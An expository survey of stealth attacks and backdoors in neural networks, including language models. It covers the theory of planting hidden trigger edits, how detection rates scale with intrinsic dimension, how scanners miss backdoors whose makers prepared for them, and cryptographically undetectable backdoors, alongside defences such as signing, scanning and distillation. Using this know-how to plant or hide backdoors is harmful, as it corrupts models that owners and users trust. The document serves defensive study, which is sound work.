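A language model's feature vectors have thousands of coordinates, but that alone doesn't show how easily a flat cut can separate one from the others. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, therefore defined an intrinsic dimension directly in terms of separability. Draw two points *x* and *y* independently from a distribution *D*, and make a flat cut through *y* at right angles to the line from the centre to *y*. The point *x* lies on or beyond the cut if ⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ 0, where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The less often this happens, the higher the dimension. The 2024 paper replaces the zero with a threshold δ, which moves the cut outwards or inwards:

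*n*(*D*, δ) = −1 − log₂ *P*(⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ δ).

Each time the probability halves, *n* rises by 1.

For points spread uniformly through a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1, *n* equals *d* when δ is zero. As in the earlier argument about flat cuts, the cut fails to separate a given *x* from *y* only if *y* lies in a ball of radius ‖*x*‖/2, which fills a fraction ‖*x*‖ᵈ/2ᵈ of the unit ball. ‖*x*‖ᵈ is the share of the unit ball's volume closer to the centre than *x*, which averages one half for a random point. The probability that the cut fails is therefore 1/2ᵈ⁺¹. Its base-2 logarithm is −(*d* + 1), and the −1 in the definition makes *n* equal to *d*.

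When points lie on the surface of a sphere, a flat cut that touches the sphere only at *y* has no other point of the sphere on it or beyond it, so the dimension is infinite at δ = 0. Feature vectors in language models lie on a sphere after rescaling, so the 2024 paper uses a δ slightly below zero, about −0.02 in its experiments. At this setting, *n* measures how rarely the feature vectors of two random prompts point within 11.5 degrees of each other, and it no longer counts dimensions. For example, uniformly random directions in a nine-dimensional space have an *n* of about 20.

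### How often another prompt activates an edit

Each edit contains a detector, a unit that responds when a prompt's feature vector points in almost the same direction as the trigger's. In the experiments, "almost" meant within 5.7 degrees. The main theorem states that a random prompt activates the detector with probability at most

2^(−(1 + *n*)/2),

where *n* is the intrinsic dimension of the feature vectors of such prompts.

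The proof uses two prompts drawn independently. If both activate the detector, their feature vectors are each within 5.7 degrees of the trigger's, and so within 11.5 degrees of each other. By the definition of *n*, two feature vectors are that close with probability at most 2^(−(1 + *n*)). The probability that both prompts activate the detector is the square of the probability that one does, so taking the square root gives the bound.

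With *n* = 20 the limit is about 7 in 10,000, and with *n* = 40 it is about 7 in 10 million. If an owner tests a million random prompts, there could be up to 690 activations on average with *n* = 20, and up to 0.7 with *n* = 40. To guarantee a 99% chance of passing a million tests, an attacker would need *n* to be a little over 52.

These limits cover every possible trigger, including one in the most crowded part of feature space. A typical trigger is much safer for the attacker. If the trigger is a random draw from the same distribution as the test prompts, the definition of *n* gives its average activation probability without the square root. With *n* = 20, this is at most 1 in 2 million. A million test prompts would activate the detector less than 0.5 times on average, so the owner would probably see nothing unusual.

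A second theorem covers attackers who draw their trigger at random, for example from many misspelled versions of one prompt. Any fixed test prompt then activates the detector with probability at most 2^(−(1 + *n*)/2), where *n* is now the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers' features. As with image classifiers, this holds however the owner chooses the tests, provided the choice doesn't depend on the trigger. But misspelled versions of one prompt may have similar features, which would make *n* small and the bound weak. The attacker can estimate *n* beforehand, but the owner doesn't know which set of triggers to measure.

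### Experiments with three models

Sutton and colleagues tested two transformers (the most common design for language models), Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and one selective state space model, Mamba 1.4B. The prompts came from MCF, a collection of short factual statements to complete, and ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. They made 1,000 edits from each collection, one at a time, at various depths in each model. An edit counted as a success if the model's reply began with the right token and contained the whole intended answer.

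In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt from the same collection activated the detector. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension, and the guaranteed limits on such activations were much weaker there. Intrinsic dimension peaked about halfway through the network, which is also where edits worked best. Widening the detector also weakened the limits. When it responded to anything within 18 degrees of the trigger, the limit was roughly 10% or more in most layers.

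The researchers also ran the detectors for 1,000 MCF edits on Pile-10k, a varied collection of documents. No detector activated on any of the 9,710 documents tested with Llama or the 8,640 tested with GPT-J. For Mamba, the average false activation rate was about 0.016%.

From each collection, the attacks used 500 prompts with typing errors and 300 with an unexpected sentence in front. Other misspellings of the same prompt rarely activated the detector. These results exclude triggers whose detector also responded to the correctly spelled prompt, so they don't show how often a random misspelling would be distinctive enough to serve as a trigger.

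The edits hardly affected ordinary performance. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a single edit raised it by an average of 0.07% in Llama and 0.08% in GPT-J. ROME, an earlier method for changing facts stored in a model, raised it by 3.6% in Llama and 6.8% in GPT-J. Most of the small increase from stealth edits in later layers came from removing an existing unit to make room for the detector. On a short science test called tinyARC, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.90% to 48.44% after each of three different edits, and removing the unit without adding an edit lowered it to the same figure. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, stayed at about 12.6%, but the test could hardly have revealed any damage because that score is so close to guessing.

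An owner who compared exact scores instead of benchmark results could still notice that a unit was missing. These edits pass a test with a small tolerance ε, but may fail one that requires every score to stay identical.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that all families of modern language models are vulnerable. The theorems apply to a model of any size, but the strength of their guarantee depends on *n*, which has to be measured for each model. The experiments used three models, all small by current standards, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

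### Why normalisation helps the attacker

Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature vector to a standard length. Apart from a fixed stretch and shift, this puts all the vectors on the surface of a sphere. A flat cut just below the surface then separates only a small cap around the trigger from the rest of the sphere. Without normalisation, a much longer vector could cross the cut even if it pointed in a rather different direction from the trigger.

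Sutton and colleagues conclude that the two common types of normalisation, RMSNorm and LayerNorm, make models more susceptible to stealth attacks. The geometry supports this, but all three models in the experiments use one of these types, so the experiments didn't include a model without normalisation for comparison.

### Correcting single errors

The property that hides an attack also lets an engineer correct one wrong answer without changing the others. Engineers could already correct a classifier's errors with flat cuts in feature space. For language models, Sutton and colleagues designed the "jet-pack", a separate block that engineers insert into an existing network. It holds one detector and one corrected response for each error. Engineers can add or delete corrections individually, and a detector that isn't activated contributes exactly zero.

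The jet-pack has its own normalisation step, which first subtracts the average feature vector of a sample of ordinary text to spread out the directions of the feature vectors. In one layer of GPT-J, this gave an intrinsic dimension of 16.7, compared with 13.9 for GRACE, an earlier correction method that compares each input with stored feature vectors. The guaranteed limit on false activation was about 0.2%, compared with about 0.6% for GRACE, although the two methods performed similarly in practice.

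In the largest test, a single jet-pack held 10,000 corrections from MCF, and at least 99.8% of them still worked when all were present. The researchers then ran Wikipedia text and the 10,877 remaining MCF prompts through each model and counted a false activation whenever any of the 10,000 detectors responded. The values of *n* below follow from the guaranteed limits for Wikipedia.

| Model | *n*, Wikipedia | Limit per detector, Wikipedia | Limit per detector, MCF | Any detector activated, Wikipedia | Any detector activated, MCF |
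|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0% | 0.08% |
| GPT-J | 17 | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 21 | 0.05% | 0.48% | 0% | 0.06% |

The guarantees are very conservative. If every detector in Llama had activated at its limit of 0.18%, an average MCF prompt would have activated 18 of them. In fact, fewer than one prompt in 1,000 activated any.

Such narrow edits suit an attacker, who wants only the exact trigger to work, better than an engineer correcting a factual error. The engineer usually wants the model to give the right answer however a user words the question. Sutton and colleagues aimed only to change the response to a single prompt and did not test rephrased questions. They also counted any answer that differed from the one in the collection as a hallucination, whether or not it was false. The results therefore show that engineers can replace thousands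 of specific answers with little side effect, but not that the model has learned the corrected facts.

### Marking and locking models

In 2025, Sutton and colleagues proposed "stains", hidden detectors for identifying stolen image models. Stains can also help make a stolen copy useless. A lock combines a stain with a "disruptor", which spoils the model's output unless a small patch in the corner of the picture activates the detector. Removing the detector doesn't unlock the model, because the disruptor then stays on.

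They tested stains and locks on widely used networks for classifying pictures and finding objects in them. In the staining experiments, no ordinary picture activated a detector more strongly than the detector's own trigger did. In most cases, unlocked models performed almost as well as the originals. A lock placed too early in the network had too few dimensions for a reliable detector. Placing it too late required a patch so large that it could hide part of the picture.

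A stealth edit's detector points towards the features of a real prompt, so it is selective only if other prompts' features spread out widely. A stain's detector instead points in a random direction, and ordinary pictures rarely activate it if their features vary mainly in a few directions of a much larger space. The 2025 bound on false activation is roughly the total variance of the features divided by *d*(Δ − ‖μ‖)², where *d* is the number of coordinates, μ is the average feature vector and Δ is the detector's threshold. With a total variance of 1, 4,096 coordinates and a threshold 0.5 above ‖μ‖, the bound is about 0.1%. It shrinks only in proportion to 1/*d*, much more slowly than the exponential bounds for stealth attacks.

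Because staining needs no training, a thief can also add a stain to a stolen model and claim to own it, which Sutton and colleagues acknowledge is easy. A stain therefore shows that someone who knew the secret trigger edited the model, but it doesn't prove who built it.

Other researchers have used editing to mark language models. *EditMF* (2025) inserts fictional facts into a model as a fingerprint, which affects its other output less than further training would. *EditMark* (2025) tests whether marked text looks natural. The average perplexity of 1,000 short marked texts was close to that of ordinary web and news text, so a thief could not easily use perplexity to pick out the marked answers.

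## How can a stealth attack be prevented or found?

An owner who has a trusted copy of a model can find any stealth attack by comparing the two files. Without a trusted copy, the owner has to look for signs of tampering in the model, or process the model in a way that might remove a backdoor without finding it. Scanners for language models have found most of the backdoors in their tests, but attackers had planted most of those through training data. Cryptographers have proved that there are backdoors no practical examination can detect.

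### Checking that the file has not changed

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, and altering a single weight gives a completely different string. A stealth attack that leaves the model's outputs on the validation set unchanged therefore changes the hash. To sign a model, the publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that anyone who verifies the signature knows nobody altered the file on its way from the publisher.

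The main specification for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its signatures cover the hash of every file in a model's directory, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue this way, but operators who download a model still have to set up the signature check themselves. Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate to a publisher who logs in, then records the signature in a public log. The log shows who signed the file but not which website distributed it.

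Other records describe how the publisher made a file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) summarises SLSA, a framework whose records name the builder, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. A bill of materials lists what a model contains, including its datasets. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists one such format, CycloneDX, which is now the standard ECMA-424. It also lists an Internet-Draft, a proposal that is not yet a standard, for certifying a model's life from training data to output.

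These checks have several gaps:

- A publisher may sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates and configuration files, which signing the whole release would have prevented.
- Legitimate changes also break a signature. Many users compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which changes most of the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that someone has to hash and sign the model again after every such step, and that this is slow on ordinary processors for models of a terabyte or more.
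- Checking the stored file doesn't reveal changes made in memory, as in the OneFlip attack. Tyukin and colleagues suggest computing fast hashes repeatedly while the model runs.

The most serious gap is that a signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. If a member of the publisher's team alters the model before it is signed, the signature is valid and every later check of it passes, because the customer's copy matches what the publisher signed.

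Closing this gap requires evidence about the training itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers having the supplier prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof only helps a customer who knows which program to run but lacks the computers to run it, because a customer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed program to check against.

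### Leaving the attacker less room

Tyukin and colleagues also propose making models harder to attack. Under their bounds, an attack is more likely to succeed when the feature space has more dimensions, so they suggest rewriting a wide network as an equivalent one with more but narrower layers just before sharing it. They also suggest pruning, or removing units the network doesn't need. For inevitability results in general, Higham similarly suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension at each layer and reducing it if necessary.

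Tyukin and colleagues did not test the attack on a pruned or rewritten network, so the amount of protection and the loss of accuracy are unknown. Their experiments give only indirect evidence. An attacker could make up for having fewer directions by moving the trigger's features farther from the original picture's, and most attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded with only about nine active features. An owner would probably have to reduce a layer to well below nine dimensions to stop most attacks, and most layers could not work with so few.

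Pruning removes spare units that an attacker could replace unnoticed, but it doesn't stop an attacker from adding a unit. It also leaves some spare units behind, since most of the MNIST networks still had one even with only ten units in the attacked layer. When removing a unit from a small layer changed the network's answers, it tended to change many of them, so pruning too far harms the network.

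Sutton and colleagues found that, in language models, the same intrinsic dimension *n* determines how precisely an engineer can correct a model and how well an attacker can hide an edit. Reducing *n* from 20 to 10 would raise the guaranteed limit on how often other prompts activate an edit from 0.07% to 2.2%. The owner would have a better chance of noticing an attack, but each legitimate correction could also affect more prompts. Sutton and colleagues suggest that training influences *n* but did not test a way to lower it. A layer with too few dimensions also forces concepts to overlap, which can make adversarial examples easier to find.

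Tyukin and colleagues also propose hiding the network's gradients, so that finding an accurate trigger takes more computation. They concede that attackers can often get around this, as attackers did with many defences against adversarial examples. Hiding gradients would do little to protect language models, because the attacker starts from a chosen prompt and doesn't need to search for a trigger.

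### Examining a suspect model

An owner who has a trusted copy of the model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. A stealth attack then appears as a change to one or a few units, with every other weight the same. The attack is much harder to find this way if the supplier has also fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task), because fine-tuning can change every weight slightly.

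Several scanners published in 2026 work without a trusted copy. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises, lets a language model generate text freely in the hope that it will repeat poisoned training examples it memorised. It then looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger, using a statistic computed from the weights without running the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence into one verdict.

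*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs no access to the weights. It feeds a model's output back in as the next prompt, over and over, and watches for the backdoor to activate. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small sets of add-on weights for image generators by trying every token in the vocabulary. The results were:

| Scanner | Backdoors found | False alarms |
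|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 14 of 14 backdoors | not a test of clean models |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 models | 5 of 5 clean models rated "suspicious" |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | 2.16% of iterations | 0.17% of iterations on clean models |
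| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% of add-ons | 10.95% of clean add-ons |

Most of these samples are small. Even with no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner that rated all five clean models "suspicious" rated the three tampered ones "backdoored", so it distinguished the two groups but never cleared a model.

A false-alarm rate of 11% is high if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 add-ons have a backdoor. At TokenScanner's rates, the scan would flag about 97 of them along with 1,084 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged add-ons would have a backdoor. False alarms also accumulate when a scanner runs many times on one model. If the iterations of the output-to-input loop were independent, 100 of them would find a backdoor 89% of the time but raise a false alarm on 16% of clean models.

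A scanner can also fail against an attacker who knows how it works. The weight statistic that detected all 14 ordinary backdoors missed all 16 made by an attacker who had prepared for it, and these precautions didn't make the backdoors less effective. In eight of the 16 models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but the scanner's rule for combining results across parts no longer identified it.

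#### Do these scanners apply to stealth attacks?

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned their backdoors from poisoned data. The backdoored models in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about half of the 125 language models tested, also learned them this way. The Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on memorised training examples. A stealth attack involves no training, so it leaves no such examples and the scanner has no obvious way to find it.

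Memorised examples can be scarce in the text a poisoned model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free generation on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's own score, based on the model's internal activations, ranked this question second out of 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

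Some methods search for text that makes the model misbehave. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found triggers that worked almost as well as the planted ones on 712 harmful questions, and sometimes better. Most were garbled strings that didn't resemble the planted triggers. An untampered language model may also give harmful answers to some garbled strings, which would be the counterpart of adversarial examples, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

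An owner can also monitor the model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's features, detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave. The probes scored a prompt that activated the backdoor higher than one that didn't in over 99% of comparisons. The researchers had planted these backdoors through training. An attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to evade it.

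An owner could remove the simplest stealth attack by deleting every unit that outputs exactly zero on all validation inputs. The attack's added unit is one of these, and deleting them all would not change any validation result. However, the network may lose units it needs for rare but legitimate inputs. This method would also miss an added unit that responds slightly to ordinary inputs, or one in a language model whose units are never exactly zero.

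### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Fine-tuning on clean data is the most common way to try to disable an unknown backdoor, but it has little direct effect on a unit that stays silent. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output. When a rectified linear unit outputs zero, a small change to its weights still gives zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. If no fine-tuning example activates the unit, only weight decay can change its weights. Fine-tuning may still disable the attack by altering earlier layers so that the trigger no longer activates the unit, but many people fine-tune only the last few layers.

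A supplier can even make the whole network resist fine-tuning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proves that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent can't change, whatever data the owner uses. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

Distillation, which trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of the suspect one, has a better theoretical basis. If the tampered model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on every input used for the imitation, the student learns exactly what it would have learned from the original, so the extra unit cannot affect it. The rarer the trigger, the less likely it is to appear among these inputs, so the rarity that hides a stealth attack from tests also makes it less likely to reach the student. But distillation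 requires a full training run, the student is often less accurate, and its starting weights must come from someone the owner trusts.

#### Removal with a proof

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, one can remove a stealth attack without detecting it. The proof builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, with results wrapping around at a fixed limit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, one picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out *u*.

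Each of the three steps is about 85% reliable, so the whole calculation is right about 61% of the time, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* itself wrong. Repeating it with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 1%. This corrects the program's answers without identifying the inputs it gets wrong.

The same idea can protect a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. For example, if the answer is a linear function *f* of the input and *a* + *b* − *c* = *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) − *f*(*c*). The defender can therefore work out the answer for a suspicious input *x* from the model's answers for *a*, *b* and *c*, without running the model on *x*. The defender chooses these three points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. An attacker who had corrupted the model's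 answers for many such inputs would have ruined its accuracy, so most of the answers must be close to correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, their method produces an entire clean model. In each case, the defender only needs to query the suspect model, and the proof holds however the attacker changed it. The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though some may still be wrong.

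The proof needs an assumption about the task, and nobody has shown that a suitable assumption holds for recognising photographs or answering questions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work for real models.

Randomised smoothing also combines a model's answers at several points, but they all lie near the suspicious input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Smoothing removes a backdoor that depends on a small change to the input, if the defender knows how large the change can be and adds enough noise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* notes that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change.

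### When no examination can find the backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* considers a supplier who trains a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The paper proves two kinds of result, which differ in what the examiner may inspect:

| Type of result | Models covered | What the examiner may inspect |
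|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | The model's answers to inputs the examiner chooses |
| White-box | Random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, both with one hidden layer | The architecture, all the weights and the training data |

In the black-box result, an examiner who could read the model's code might notice the mechanism that checks for the supplier's digital signature. But without the key, even that examiner could not find an input that activates the mechanism. Seeing inputs the supplier has altered doesn't help anyone create new ones either.

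The white-box result shows how a supplier can hide the existence of a backdoor. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. This backdoor is easier for others to use, because anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out how to alter other inputs.

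Comparison with the original would expose an ordinary stealth attack, but in the white-box result no untampered original ever existed.

#### Robust classifiers and their vulnerable doubles

An altered input that activates one of these backdoors is an adversarial example for the tampered model. Anyone with enough skill may find a natural adversarial example, but only the holder of the key can efficiently find one that a backdoor created.

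The 2022 paper uses this connection to show a limit on testing. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in this method, the result is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No practical test can pass the robust classifier and fail the vulnerable one, because such a test would detect the backdoor. This limit applies to every training method if the tester can only query the model, but only to methods with a white-box backdoor if the tester can read the weights.

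Certificates of robustness can still be valid, but this limits which models can get them. A correct method cannot certify the vulnerable classifier, because the certificate would be false. Since the method can't distinguish the two classifiers, it must almost always fail to certify the robust one as well. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it certifies the smoothed classifier, not the original.

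#### How far the impossibility results reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The examiner therefore knows what a clean model should look like, and the proof shows that the tampered weights fit that distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of clean weights for a deep trained network. A later construction covers arbitrary networks, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that remains impractical.

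Two other papers from 2026 study networks closer to modern ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues that every trained network already contains directions in feature space that an attacker could use as a backdoor, because separating classes requires such directions. The paper only conjectures that backdoors built on them are undetectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a large class of deep networks. The weights of tampered and clean models have almost the same probability distribution, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a model had been tampered with. The backdoor produces a different kind of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs get unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody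 without the key can find such a pair in a reasonable time.

### When an examiner can find the backdoor

Detection becomes easier if the examiner doesn't have to judge the model as a whole but only whether one particular input activates a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
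2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the same class that differs from *f* at the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

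In a strategy resembling distillation, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and reports a backdoor if most predictions differ from the suspect function's label. In a class of functions with limited flexibility, a function that is normal almost everywhere but odd at one point is unusual, and learning from a random sample tends to produce a more normal one.

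For *d* = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the proof limits the defender's error to about 1.5%, using samples of about 200,000 inputs. Large networks are far more flexible, and with a VC dimension of 8 billion, the same proof would guarantee better results than a coin toss only if the attack affected fewer than about four inputs in a trillion. Each sample would also need about 50 billion inputs.

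The game also gives the attacker a random trigger, whereas a real attacker can choose one. Christiano and colleagues need the trigger to be random because otherwise an attacker could choose an original function that behaves oddly at the trigger, then remove the odd behavior. The defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

They then consider defenders with realistic computing power. If an efficient program can learn every function in a class from examples, that class has an efficient defence. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size if certain cryptographic tools, including indistinguishability obfuscation, exist.

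Decision trees show that defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree is a set of branching yes-or-no questions, with an answer at the end of each branch. A branch with *k* questions applies to one in 2ᵏ random inputs, so a change that affects very few inputs requires a long branch. If the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the branches that the trigger follows in the two trees must have at least 60 questions between them, so at least one has 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 branches, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of following a branch that long, so the long branch almost certainly belongs to the altered tree. The defender can therefore check an input just by counting the questions on the branch it follows.

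A similar check for a neural network would flag any input that activates a unit almost no other input activates. The simplest stealth attack relies on such a unit. The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that comparable fast defences exist for other functions that are constant over separate regions.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another positive result, for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The model has to learn from the poisoned examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when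 the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was hard.

This result does not cover stealth attacks, because the attacker writes the rule directly into the weights. Kaneko's theorem also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. If a stealth attack has a single trigger, a defender with such an example has already found the attack.
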